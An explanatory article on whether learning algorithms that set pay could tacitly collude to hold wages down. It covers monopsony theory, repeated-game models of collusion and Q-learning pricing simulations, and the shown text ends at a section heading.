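# Can learning algorithms that set pay tacitly collude to hold wages down?

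## How employers set pay, and what collusion by software would mean

Algorithmic wage collusion would occur if the software that competing employers use to set pay kept wages below the level that competition between them would produce. Employers and labour platforms increasingly let programs set or recommend pay, and some of these programs learn by trial and error. In simulations of product markets, learning programs have arrived at high prices without communicating with each other. Employers gain from low wages as sellers gain from high prices, so the same behaviour in a labour market would lower pay. Whether this happens is unknown and hard to establish, because wages are often well below the value of the work for reasons unrelated to collusion.

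### Monopsony power

In a perfectly competitive labour market, an employer who cut pay by one cent would lose every worker to a rival. *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets* (Naidu and Dube, 2024) estimates that in practice a 10 per cent pay cut would drive away perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of workers, even in big cities in rich countries. Monopsony power is an employer's ability to pay workers less than their marginal product (the revenue that one more worker's labour adds) without losing all of them. Joan Robinson introduced the term to economics in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933). Its Greek roots refer to a single buyer, as Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026) point out in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, but the modern concept does not require one.

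Employers have more power to set wages when there are few of them, as in a company town. They also gain power because searching for a job takes time and workers hear about only some of the jobs open to them, often through friends. A third source is that people want different things from a job. Two cashiers on the same pay may value their shops differently because of the commute, the manager or the hours, and each will accept a somewhat lower wage to stay in a job that suits them. Caldwell and colleagues think these differing preferences are probably the largest source of employers' power.

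Search costs alone can push pay very low. In *Labor Monopsony and the Limits of the Law*, Naidu and Posner (2021) describe a 1971 model by Peter Diamond in which firms and workers are identical and workers face a cost to look for another job. Every firm ends up offering exactly what a worker could get by staying out of work. Workers don't search because every firm pays the same, so a firm would gain nothing by paying more. The wage is as low as a cartel could push it, even though the firms don't coordinate.

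How far an employer can underpay depends on the labour supply elasticity it faces, written ε: the percentage change in the labour supplied to it when its own pay changes by one per cent. Suppose each worker adds an amount MRP (marginal revenue product) per hour, and the employer posts one wage, w, for everybody. Its profit is (MRP − w) multiplied by the number of workers who come at that wage. A higher wage attracts more of them but also costs more for everyone who would have come anyway. Profit peaks where the two effects balance, at

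(MRP − w) / w = 1/ε, which rearranges to w = MRP × ε/(1 + ε).

With an elasticity of 4, a worker who adds $25 an hour earns $20. The $5 gap, 20 per cent of the marginal product, is the markdown. With an elasticity of 2 the wage falls to about $16.67, and as the elasticity grows without limit the markdown approaches zero. Some economists express the markdown as a share of the wage instead, which makes the same $5 gap 25 per cent, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

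The elasticity in the formula applies when one employer changes its pay and its rivals do not. A worker who leaves that employer can go to another or stop working. If every employer in the market cut pay together, workers could only leave by stopping work, so employers acting together face a lower elasticity than any of them faces alone. Naidu and Posner cite market-wide elasticities between 0.1 and 1. At an elasticity of 1, employers maximising their joint profit would pay the $25 worker $12.50, the collusive wage. Collusion would move pay towards that level from the $20 in the earlier example, which is the Nash wage. At the Nash wage, no employer can gain by changing its own pay alone when the game is played once.

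### How much power employers have

Patrick Kline, an economist at Berkeley, recalls in RFBerlin's *Handbook Talk with Patrick Kline* that the profession used to treat monopsony as a fringe viewpoint. Estimates have since accumulated. Caldwell and colleagues collected 73 studies and found a median elasticity of 1.9, with the middle half between 1.2 and 3.7. By the formula, the median implies pay of about two-thirds of marginal product, and the middle half implies 55 to 79 per cent. Azar and Marinescu (2024), in *Monopsony power in the labor market*, give a milder range, in which wages would rise by 15 to 50 per cent if monopsony power disappeared.

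The estimated elasticity depends a good deal on the method. Estimates average above 4 in studies that track how firms respond to a surge in demand for their products, and about 2 in experiments that vary pay directly. Part of the difference may come from firms that recruit harder as they raise pay, which makes workers look more responsive to pay than they are. Workers also need months or years to move, so long-run elasticities can be three times the short-run ones.

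The lowest well-known figure comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market that appears to have almost no friction. Anyone can post small tasks, some of which take less than a minute, and workers anywhere can pick them up. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, analysed a large set of posted tasks and five experiments that randomised pay. Both approaches gave an elasticity of about 0.1, which means that an employer who raised pay by 10 per cent would attract only about 1 per cent more labour. Taken literally, the formula implies that an employer who exploited this fully would pay workers 9 per cent of what their work was worth.

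Ride-hailing looks more competitive, though far from perfectly so. In experiments that Caldwell and colleagues describe, Uber offered drivers 10 to 50 per cent more per trip for a week. Drivers who could also work for Lyft responded much more strongly than those who could not, so a second platform does limit the first's power over pay. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, studied platforms for short-term remote work and found that workers kept a substantial share of the gains, even though job seekers far outnumbered jobs. Clients also find searching difficult, and workers differ enough that they do not compete directly.

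The most sustained objection to this literature comes from Manne, Albrecht and Auer (2025) of the International Center for Law & Economics. In *Labor Monopsony and Antitrust Enforcement*, they note that the elasticity estimates they reviewed range from 0.1 to 4.2, which would put pay anywhere between 9 and 81 per cent of marginal product. In a simple model, an elasticity of 0.1 across a whole economy would leave labour with 8 per cent of national income, whereas the real share is closer to 60 per cent.

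They also doubt that a measured markdown always shows power over wages. A plain salon might charge $20 for a haircut while a luxury salon charges $40 for what looks to an economist like the same cut. The luxury salon may need to pay its hairdressers only $21 an hour. The remaining $19 looks like a markdown but could be the owner's return on the décor and the brand. Finally, concentration looks modest in the fullest data. On the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squared market shares of employers and equals 1 when there is only one, the average local labour market in the United States fell from 0.16 in 1976 to 0.12 in 2015. American merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated above 0.18.

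The law professor Eric Posner answers that thousands of markets can be highly concentrated even if the average one is not, and that hospital mergers slowed wage growth for staff with hospital-specific skills. Manne and Albrecht replied in Truth on the Market's *Labor Antitrust a Solution in Search of Evidence* (2024) that thousands may be a small share of 100,000 or more markets. They added that the same mergers did not change the pay of workers without such skills.

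Falling concentration does little to weaken the broader case, however. Naidu and Posner had already argued that much monopsony power is "frictional", arising from search costs and differing tastes, and would exist even in a market with hundreds of employers. The salon example is a good reason for caution about markdowns inferred from company accounts, but it does not apply to experiments that change pay and count who stays. The 8 per cent labour share comes from an elasticity of 0.1, which is lower than at least nine-tenths of the estimates that Caldwell and colleagues collected, so it mostly shows that Mechanical Turk is not representative of the economy.

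Kline (2025), in *Labor Market Monopsony*, acknowledges that many estimates imply implausibly large profit margins, and suggests that elasticities that vary with the wage and firms' adjustment costs may explain this. Employers may also use less than their full power over wages because underpaid workers put in less effort. There is good evidence that employers commonly have some power over wages, but weaker evidence on how much of it they use. Either way, a wage below marginal product is not by itself a sign of collusion.

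### Collusion, and programs that learn

Explicit collusion is coordination by agreement, such as when hospital managers meet to fix a rate for nurses. Competition law forbids it. Tacit collusion is coordination on a jointly profitable price or wage without communication or agreement. Each employer keeps pay low because it expects the others to do the same, and to respond if it raises pay.

Nobody knows how common either kind of collusion is among employers. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that anyone who thought employers rarely colluded knew little of the world, and economists still quote him, partly because they lack data. Caldwell and colleagues list a few documented cases, including American technology firms, Belgian coal mines and an employers' association in the Indian textile industry, and call for more research. They also find mixed evidence on whether employers react to each other's pay.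 When hospitals for American veterans raised nurses' wages, nearby hospitals raised theirs, but one study found no effect on pay at other firms in the same labour markets when large low-wage employers adopted company-wide minimum wages.

A learning agent is a program that improves its choices from experience. In this case it posts a wage, observes the result (how many people took the job, how much profit followed, perhaps what rivals paid) and updates its estimate of how good that wage is in that situation. Most of the time it picks the wage that has done best so far, but it occasionally tries another in case that one does better. Q-learning, the method in many of the simulations, works this way. The programmer supplies the goal, usually profit, and the list of permitted wages, but need not write any rule about rivals, so if the program comes to hold pay down in step with a competitor's,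 it is possible that nobody intended this.

### Four reasons for the same low wage

Suppose two warehouses in one town each gain $25 in revenue from an hour's work, and pay at both averages $18 an hour. We can tell little from that average alone about why pay is at that level.

The simplest explanation is monopsony power. If each warehouse faces an elasticity of about 2.6, $18 is the most profitable wage for each, given what the other pays, and neither needs software to arrive at it.

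Unlike collusion, individualised pay requires only one employer. Here $18 is only an average, and one person may get $15 and another $21 for the same shift, because software has predicted the least that each will accept. Critics call this algorithmic wage discrimination. In the standard account of monopsony, an employer posts one wage for everyone, partly because it cannot see who would work for less. Software that can predict this weakens the protection that privacy gave workers.

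Two warehouses might instead buy pay advice from the same vendor. Each sends the vendor its payroll data, the vendor recommends $18 to both, and both follow the recommendation. Their managers never need to speak to each other, and the vendor's software may be as simple as a spreadsheet. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy if the employers have in effect agreed to coordinate through the vendor. Salary benchmarking, in which a third party supplies aggregated data on what other employers pay, can be harmless, but employers can also use it to coordinate pay in this way.

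Tacit collusion between independent learning algorithms doesn't require a shared vendor or predictions about individual workers. Suppose two warehouses each run their own program, and the only information that passes between them is the pay they advertise. The Nash wage is $20, but both pay $18. Each program has learned that when it raises pay above $18, the other soon raises pay too and both warehouses earn less than before, so both programs keep pay at $18.

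A remedy for one of these causes will often not address the others. Cutting off a vendor's data would not help workers whose employers simply face little competition, and a ban on individual offers would not change a uniform wage of $18. The causes can also combine, as when a vendor sets pay worker by worker for several competing clients.

### Where software sets pay today

Ride-hailing and food delivery have gone furthest in using software to set pay. The platform's software prices each job and has plenty of data on workers to draw on. According to the law professor Veena Dubal, whose research CBS News reported, platforms collect details of where workers live, when they work, how much they aim to earn and which jobs they tend to turn down. Staffing apps, which fill single shifts in hospitals and warehouses, can also set a rate for each shift and adjust it as demand changes. For salaried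 jobs, software more often recommends pay than decides it, as when a salary tool shows a manager a range for a new hire.

Elsewhere, pay-setting software is harder to spot. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages*, it is usually built into scheduling, timekeeping and payroll systems, as thresholds, automatic deductions and eligibility rules, rather than supplied as a separate product.

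In *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025), Dubal and the political scientist Wilneida Negrón tried to measure how far individualised pay had spread beyond gig work. They reviewed 500 vendors of AI products for managing labour and judged 20 to be at high risk of producing it. Five of these made products for customer service, four for health care, one for last-mile delivery and one for manufacturing, while nine sold across sectors. Sixteen of the 20 linked their products directly to payroll or human-resources systems. Most did not show workers the data or logic behind their pay. Dubal and Negrón name Intuit, Salesforce and Colgate-Palmolive among the companies that use such tools.

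The audit is better evidence of what vendors offer than of what employers do with it. Dubal and Negrón assessed products but did not measure wages. For several vendors, they write only that they "suspect" customers use the software to shape pay. They also favour a ban on automating pay with real-time data. The figure of 20 vendors out of 500 is not an estimate of the share of employers or workers affected. Assessing tacit collusion would also require knowing whether employers who compete for the same workers run such software at the same time, and whether any of it adjusts pay in response to a rival's.

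## Why tacit wage collusion could hold or break down

When two employers both pay less than the Nash wage, either could gain by paying a little more and taking workers from the other. Tacit collusion lasts only if each expects the other to respond in a way that wipes out the gain. Economists study this as a repeated game, in which the same firms can react to each other's earlier choices. Most of the theory is about sellers tempted to cut prices, rather than employers tempted to raise pay. Labour markets differ from product markets in ways that affect both an employer's temptation to raise pay and its rival's response.

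### A market with two employers

In *Implications of algorithmic wage setting on online labor platforms*, Dawid, Harting and Neugart (2023) test pay-setting algorithms in a model duopsony, a labour market with two employers. The model has 104 workers spread evenly around a circle, with the employers at opposite points. A worker's dislike of an employer's tasks grows with distance from that employer at a rate e, and a job is worth its wage minus this dislike. Each worker takes the better job, or neither if both are worth less than not working.

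As long as everyone works, the number of workers at firm i is

Lᵢ = (wᵢ − wⱼ)/e + N/2,

where wᵢ is its own wage, wⱼ its rival's wage and N the number of workers in the market. Each worker adds A = 30 to revenue, so the firm's profit is (A − wᵢ)Lᵢ. With e at 0.2, firms that pay the same have 52 workers each, and a firm that pays 1 more than its rival takes five workers from it.

At the Nash wage of 19.6, each worker yields a profit of 10.4 and each firm earns 540.8. A slightly higher wage would attract workers at a rate of five per unit of pay, adding 5 × 10.4 = 52 in profit per unit, but the extra pay for existing staff would cost the same amount. Neither firm therefore gains by changing its wage.

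Firms that maximised their joint profit would have no reason to compete for these workers. They could cut pay to 5.2, the collusive wage, below which the workers halfway between them, who like neither job much, would stop working. Each firm would then earn 1,289.6. Each would still have 52 workers producing as much as before, so collusion would only transfer 14.4 from each worker to their employer. This assumes that nobody stops working until pay falls below 5.2. Where lower pay leads people to stop working, collusion also reduces employment.

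If one firm pays 5.2, the other earns the most by paying 12.4. It then attracts 88 of the 104 workers and earns 1,548.8 per period until its rival reacts.

Suppose each firm pays 5.2 until the other departs from it, and 19.6 for ever afterwards. The threat is credible because 19.6 is the best wage for each firm when the other pays it too. The discount factor, δ, is the value a firm places today on 1 of profit in the next period. Keeping to the collusive wage pays if

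1,289.6/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,548.8 + 540.8 × δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least 259.2/1,008, or about 0.26. A firm that raised pay would gain 259.2 once and lose 748.8 in every later period. The retaliation could also be much shorter. Under a reward-punishment strategy in which both firms pay the Nash wage for one period and then return to 5.2, δ needs to be at least 0.35.

Real firms are usually more patient than that. If a period lasts a year and a firm discounts future profit at 10 per cent, its discount factor is about 0.9. It is harder to explain how the firms would get to 5.2 without talking, because patient firms could sustain any common wage between 5.2 and 19.6. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) acknowledge in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, that the theory does not predict which of the possible outcomes an industry will reach.

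### How much collusion can take

The results depend heavily on e, the strength of workers' preferences between the two jobs. The table shows the same calculation for other values of e, with everything else unchanged.

| e | Nash wage | Collusive wage | Lowest δ at which collusion holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.8 | 2.6 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 19.6 | 5.2 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 14.4 | 7.8 | 0.10 |
| 0.385 | 10.0 | 10.0 | nothing to gain |

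Once e reaches about 0.38, each firm's workers would rather stop working than take the other firm's job at the wage it pays. Each firm then pays what a lone employer would pay, and coordinating with the other adds nothing to its profit. Workers still earn only a third of what they produce, but this is due to monopsony power rather than collusion.

The two labour supply elasticities explain the pattern. At the Nash wage of 19.6, each firm faces an elasticity of about 1.9, which happens to match the median estimate for real employers. Colluding firms face the market-wide elasticity, which is zero at that wage because everyone keeps working if both firms cut pay together. They can therefore cut pay from 65 per cent of marginal product to 17 per cent.

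Real workers have more alternatives, including jobs in other industries, so some would leave the market as pay fell. If the market's labor supply elasticity were 0.5 instead of 1, the collusive wage for the worker who adds $25 an hour would be about $8.30 instead of $12.50. A legal minimum wage may keep employers from cutting pay that far.

The gap between the two elasticities therefore limits how much employers can gain by colluding. This means very low pay can be a reason to doubt collusion. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where the estimated elasticity for a single employer is already about 0.1, employers would gain little by coordinating.

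### When workers are slow to move

In the table, collusion becomes easier to sustain as workers become more attached to their employers, because a raise attracts fewer workers from other firms. Collusion also becomes less worthwhile, because the firms would compete less for workers even without it.

Masur and Posner (2023), in *Horizontal Collusion and Parallel Wage Setting in Labor Markets*, emphasize the first effect most. They argue that collusion should be more stable among employers than among sellers, because changing jobs is much harder than changing brands. Workers have to search for a new job, they lose the value of skills specific to their old firm, and a new employer may suspect that the old one was glad to see them go. American workers stay in a job for about four years on average. An employer must therefore offer a large raise to hire a rival's workers, which makes poaching less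 attractive.

The same difficulty protects an employer from retaliation, because its own workers won't leave easily either. Masur and Posner accept this point and say the overall effect is complex. Ivaldi and colleagues likewise call the effect of customer loyalty in product markets ambiguous. In the duopsony model, the temptation shrinks faster than the punishment, but e measures tastes rather than the time or cost of moving, so the result applies only loosely here.

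Mobility also varies between workers and over time. Employers court new graduates with recruitment campaigns and internships, but compete much less for people who already have jobs. Collusion over starting pay would therefore have to suppress more competition, and each employer would have more reason to break it. Naidu and Dube report that when labour became scarce after the pandemic, workers without a degree became much more likely to leave low-paying employers for better-paying ones. An employer that breaks collusion by raising pay would gain most at such times.

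### Pay that is hard to target and hard to cut

Employers often can't offer higher pay only to new hires and withdraw it later, as a shop can with a discount for new customers, because staff resent colleagues who earn more for the same work and strongly resist cuts in their own pay. Masur and Posner give the example of a firm with 50 employees on $100,000 that wants to hire ten people from a competitor at $110,000. If it must also raise everyone else to $110,000, the ten hires cost it $1.6 million a year, or $160,000 each. If the competitor then matches the raise, the firm loses its advantage but still has the higher wage bill.

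An employer that raises pay to poach a rival's workers must raise it for its whole staff and cannot easily lower it afterwards. This strongly deters poaching, but it also deters retaliation, because the rival faces the same constraint. Sellers can end a price war by putting prices back up, whereas employers may have to wait for inflation to erode the raise. A strategy that punishes for a period and then returns to the old wage is therefore difficult to carry out with salaried staff, and an employer might reasonably guess that its rival would rather lose a few workers than respond. Masur and Posner conjecture that the deterrent to poaching is the stronger effect, because a failed attempt to poach costs an employer much more than a failed discount costs a shop. This is hard to settle without evidence on how employers react to poaching.

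Many employers also change pay only once a year. Ivaldi and colleagues show that infrequent changes make collusion harder, because a firm that raises its wage above the collusive level profits for longer before its rivals respond. But in the duopsony model, with e at 0.2 and an annual discount factor of 0.9, the two employers could keep to the collusive wage even if each wage stayed fixed for 12 years.

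Gig platforms differ from salaried employers on almost all these points. A delivery app can change its rates within the day, lower them again, and offer a bonus to some couriers without telling the rest. This makes both retaliation and poaching quick and cheap, and the app can poach without raising pay for the couriers it already has.

### Seeing what a rival offers

Standard theory predicts that employers will collude more easily where they can see each other's wages, because an employer cannot respond to a raise it does not notice. Dawid and colleagues contrast two kinds of online platform. On Mechanical Turk, employers post a wage that everyone can see, and workers accept or reject it. On Upwork and Freelancer, workers bid for jobs and the agreed wage stays private.

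Secrecy doesn't rule out collusion, because an employer can also watch its own applications and resignations. In the duopsony example, a rival that raised its wage to 12.4 would cut the other firm's workforce from 52 to 16, a drop too large to miss. With more employers, each would lose fewer workers to a rival's raise, and a poor month for recruitment may have another cause. Employers would then have to retaliate on suspicion, sometimes against a rival that had done nothing. Ivaldi and colleagues analyze this problem for two sellers of an identical product who see only their own prices and sales. If demand vanishes at random in one period out of five, the discount factor they need to sustain collusion rises from 0.5 to about 0.63.

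Masur and Posner expect only one of the features they consider, secrecy, to make collusion less stable among employers than among sellers. Firms advertise starting pay but often keep raises and bonuses confidential. Secrecy also makes selective raises cheaper, because staff who do not know what their colleagues earn cannot demand equal treatment. Pay is becoming less secret as workers share theirs on sites such as Glassdoor and some American states require employers to disclose salary ranges. Masur and Posner warn that these disclosure laws could lower wages by helping employers monitor each other. This effect would be hard to isolate because transparency can also hold pay down without collusion. An employer can refuse one person a raise by pointing out that everyone else would want one too.

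Even where wages are public, other terms of a job may be hidden from rivals. An employer can keep to the common wage and offer better shifts, more interesting work or a signing bonus. A program that compares only advertised wages would miss these offers, and rivals might disagree about which of them violate an understanding about wages. Ivaldi and colleagues raise the same difficulty for sellers, who may wonder whether a Christmas promotion violates an understanding about price. Non-wage terms can also work in employers' favour, since those who cannot cut wages may let conditions deteriorate instead, which is harder for outsiders to detect.

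### The number of employers and national pay scales

Collusion is harder to sustain in a larger group because each member gets a smaller share of the joint profit and has more rivals to take workers from. For n sellers of an identical product, the lowest discount factor that supports collusion is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. By the same reasoning, five employers offering identical jobs, with an annual discount factor of 0.9, could collude only if they were able to change pay at least every two years.

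Larger groups also find it harder to settle on a wage without discussing it. Davies and Olczak found that prosecuted cartels have six members on average, often of very unequal size, which contrasts sharply with the evidence on tacit collusion. They consider the comparison indirect, but it fits the idea that larger groups usually need to talk in order to collude.

Tacit wage collusion may hold among large American law firms. In 2018 about a fifth of new law graduates started on exactly $190,000, whether in New York or in cities with much lower living costs. *Essays on Labor Demand with Market Imperfections* (Boone, 2021) attributes this to tacit collusion in a market with too many firms to count as concentrated. A few firms, above all Cravath, Swaine & Moore, match or exceed any higher offer, and others follow, sometimes within an hour. A firm that raises pay therefore gains almost no advantage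 over its rivals. Firms can easily monitor each other's pay because they use standard grades based on seniority and the trade press publishes every raise. Firms also explain in public when lower bonuses offset a higher salary, so that rivals do not mistake the change for a raise.

The median starting salary at these firms rose by more than 70 per cent between 1996 and 2000, then stayed flat until 2006. Boone finds no matching jump in productivity, which suggests that the firms could have paid more before the raises. Other commentators attribute the raises to extreme competition or a desire for bragging rights. The leading New York firms openly set salaries at an annual luncheon from 1927 to 1968, so the law firms are better evidence that coordination can outlast an agreement than that it can arise without one.

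Masur and Posner see similar patterns at the large accounting firms and investment banks. But equal pay alone is weak evidence of collusion, since competition for similar workers would also tend to equalise pay.

National pay scales can help employers collude. A company that raises pay in one town may have to raise it everywhere, which makes undercutting the collusion more expensive. Companies that compete for workers in several places can also retaliate in more than one. For example, suppose two hospital chains are the only employers of nurses in one town and face a third employer in another. If nurses saw the jobs as identical, the chains would need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to collude in the first town, and all three employers would need at least 0.67 in the second. Ivaldi and colleagues' equivalent calculation for sellers implies that the chains could collude in both towns at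 0.6 by linking them and leaving the third employer a larger share of the nurses.

But a national pay scale can also spread a local disruption. During the technology boom around 2000, Californian law firms raised salaries to keep their associates, and raised them in their New York offices too. The new rates exceeded the ceiling that New York firms had observed, and coordination broke down for a time. The leading New York firms responded by raising their own salaries, which became the national standard.

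The timing fits Ivaldi and colleagues' theoretical result that collusion is hardest to sustain when demand is unusually high, because a firm then has the most to gain from deviating and relatively little to lose later.

### The minimum wage as a focal point

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that people who need to coordinate but cannot talk to each other look for a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. In *Low-Wage Labor Markets and the Power of Suggestion* (2008), Shelkova proposed that the legal minimum wage can serve as a focal point for employers setting pay. Even if competition would push pay above the minimum, each employer may pay only the minimum, expecting the others to do the same. Before the United States adopted a federal minimum wage in 1938, the union leader John L. Lewis already feared that the minimum would become the maximum.

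Wages do cluster at the legal minimum. In the 2015 published version of the paper, Shelkova estimated that collusion could have affected 19 per cent of American service workers earning the minimum wage or less between 1990 and 2002, and up to 31 per cent at times.

These estimates are suggestive at best, because a cluster of wages at the minimum has several possible causes. The law may have raised the pay of people who earned less. An employer with monopsony power would often keep them on at the minimum, since their work was worth more than their old wage. Employers may also have offset a higher minimum by cutting benefits or demanding more work. Shelkova replies that these explanations imply the cluster should disappear as inflation erodes the minimum, but it does not. Employers may also pick convenient wages without thinking about their rivals. Naidu and Dube found a similar cluster at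 round numbers such as $10 an hour, which they attribute to unsophisticated employers. An employer with monopsony power loses little profit by setting pay slightly too high or too low.

Better evidence comes from India, where each state sets a minimum wage for garment workers. Sharma (2024), in *Collusion Among Employers in India*, found that 43 per cent of workers at firms in the industry's associations earned exactly the minimum, compared with 15 per cent at other firms. In Tirupur, the main garment centre, new members of the local association serve a two-year probation. Normally, three-quarters became permanent members, but the rate was 38 percentage points lower for those who paid above the minimum. When export prices rose slightly, non-members raised pay and hired more people, while members did neither.

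The pattern broke down after a larger shock, when labour audits in Vietnam led 26 clothing brands to move orders to India temporarily. Members who received these orders raised pay above the minimum. Members who received none then raised pay by 6.5 per cent and employment by 8.5 per cent. Non-members who received no orders raised pay by 5 per cent but lost 6 per cent of their staff, as would be expected of firms that had been acting independently and now faced busier rivals. Sharma concludes that members had been holding down both pay and hiring. On these estimates, ending the collusion would raise the average wage by 9.6 per cent and employment by 17 per cent, so the collusion reduced employment as well as transferring income from workers to employers.

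This is persuasive evidence of collusion, but less clear evidence that the collusion was tacit, since the firms belonged to an organisation that could withhold membership. It also shows that a focal point need not be bad for workers if the government can move it. In Sharma's simulations, a 50 per cent rise in the minimum wage increased average pay by 32 per cent and employment by 23 per cent. Both ended up higher than if the firms had stopped colluding, because the most productive firms still preferred to coordinate at the new minimum, and less productive firms expanded. The firms could not sustain collusion at a proposed living wage about four times the existing minimum.

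## Simulations of algorithms that set product prices

Game theory can show which prices or wages patient firms could sustain, but not whether a program that starts with no knowledge of its market would find them. Economists have mostly studied this question by having two or more learning programs compete in a simulated market for hundreds of thousands of rounds and seeing where prices settle. Like the theory, nearly all of this work is about sellers rather than employers.

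In many of these simulations, prices settle above the Nash price. Economists disagree about whether the programs learned a reward-punishment strategy or failed to learn to compete. If they failed to learn, a firm with better software could profit by cutting its price, and the high prices might not last.

### How Q-learning works

Most of the simulations use Q-learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every state (the situation it faces) and a column for every action (a price it may charge). In the best-known version, two sellers each choose from 15 prices, and the state is the pair of prices they charged in the previous period. The table therefore has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate, Q(s, a), of the discounted present and future profit from charging price a in state s.

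In each period the program looks up the row for the current state and usually charges the price with the highest estimate. It then observes its profit, π, and the new state, s′, and revises the one cell it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)].

The square brackets contain the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the best price in the new state. The learning rate, α, sets how far the estimate moves towards that sum, and δ is the discount factor. Suppose a cell holds 5.80, the program earns 0.30, and the highest estimate in the new state's row is 6.00. With δ at 0.95, the sum in brackets is 0.30 + 0.95 × 6.00 = 6.00, and with α at 0.15, the cell rises to 5.83.

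This rule lets a program learn about retaliation without a model of its rivals. If a price cut earns a good profit today but leads to a state with poor profits, that state's low value reduces the value recorded in the cell for the price cut.

The program explores to test its other estimates, picking a price at random with probability ε. In the best-known simulations, ε starts at 1 and shrinks as e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods so far. With β at 0.000004, the program picks at random 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2 per cent of the time after a million.

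A single Q-learning program in a stable environment will eventually find the best policy if it explores enough. This isn't guaranteed when two programs learn at once, because each one's environment changes as the other learns, so researchers have to run simulations to see what happens.

### High prices without communication

In the founding study, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated two sellers of similar but not identical products, each with a unit cost of 1. The Nash price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is about 1.92. The sellers' pricing programs could charge 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. They had no prior knowledge of the market, could not communicate, and were not instructed to collude. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set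 of parameters and treated a session as finished once neither program had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 periods.

They measured the outcome by the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, the average gain ranged from 70 to 90 per cent. It was 85 per cent in the combination that they studied most closely, and it shrank when they made the market less favourable to collusion.

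| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, one with a quarter of the other's costs | 71% |
| Two sellers, large random swings in demand | 70% |
| Two sellers, 100 permitted prices | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves the market at random | below 60% |

As theory predicts, the gain falls when the number of sellers rises from two to four, but part of the drop is probably an artefact of limited exploration. With four sellers the table has more than 750,000 cells, so the same amount of exploration gives each cell far fewer visits. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore more, the gain rose from 64 to about 75 per cent.

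The programs learned very slowly, taking 850,000 periods on average in the middle of the range of settings, or 97 years if each period lasted an hour. But prices started to rise well before learning finished, and a firm could train its program in a simulated market before using it in a real one. Little of what the programs learned carried over to a new opponent, though. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different sessions and let them go on learning, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

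### The forced-deviation test

High prices alone do not establish collusion. Waltman and Kaymak found in 2008 that Q-learning programs competing on quantity restrict their output, which raises prices. The programs restricted output even more when they had no memory and maximized only current profit. Such programs cannot punish rivals, so Calvano and colleagues suspected that they restricted output because they had failed to learn.

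To test whether their programs punished price cuts, the researchers let a pair settle, then overrode one program for a single period, making it charge the price that would earn the most against its rival's current price. Both programs then followed their learned strategies. In one example, both had been charging 1.78, and the rival responded by cutting its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. The program that had deviated also charged a low price, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. Deviating cost a program 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit on average, and more than 95 per cent of such deviations were unprofitable.

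Two other findings pointed towards genuine collusion. After a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices further before returning to the earlier level, which Calvano and colleagues thought would be odd for a system that was simply settling back into a stable state. The apparent collusion also mostly disappeared when they removed the means or the incentive to collude. Programs without memory priced close to the Nash level, and lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35 reduced the profit gain to 16 per cent, most of which could be due to the coarse list of prices.

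Pricing algorithms also learned to collude in simulations of other market designs. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021) simulated sellers who take turns setting prices. They reached collusive equilibria when they had few prices to choose from. With more prices available, they increasingly fell into uneven price cycles, but prices stayed above the competitive level. *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues) simulated a market in which a low price could result from weak demand or from a rival's actions. Given enough time, the programs still learned to collude. They started temporary price wars whenever they observed low prices, even when weak demand was the cause. Employers face the same uncertainty about their rivals' actions when pay is secret.

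### A failure to learn to compete

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) changed which estimates a Q-learning program revises after each period. Ordinary Q-learning is asynchronous, meaning it revises only its estimate for the price it charged. A synchronous version also calculates what every other price would have earned in that period and revises those estimates too. Among programs that maximized only current profit, this change lowered prices to the competitive level. Prices had been high because the programs never evaluated some of their options.

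Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how learning programs can collude when two sellers choose between a high price and a low one. Each program has learned about the high price while its rival was also charging it, so its estimate for that price is favourable. If both switch to the low price, the poor results lower only their estimates for the low price. Once those fall below their estimates for the high price, both programs return to the high price. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling, and it involves no punishment. With synchronous updating, where programs also update their estimates for prices they didn't charge, each would calculate that raising its price while its rival's stayed low would earn nothing. Its estimate for the high price would then fall too, and both would stay at the low price.

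Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, reply that whether programs learn genuine collusion depends on how they explore. A program that starts with very high estimates in every cell can explore mechanically, because its estimate for each price it tries falls and it moves on to another. They maintain that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. Their 2020 paper shows how much the starting estimates can matter, since programs with very high ones and no random exploration colluded almost perfectly.

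Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute seemingly collusive prices to imperfect exploration rather than to any sophistication in the algorithms. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites later work in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough did not collude.

### Whether the punishment deters anything

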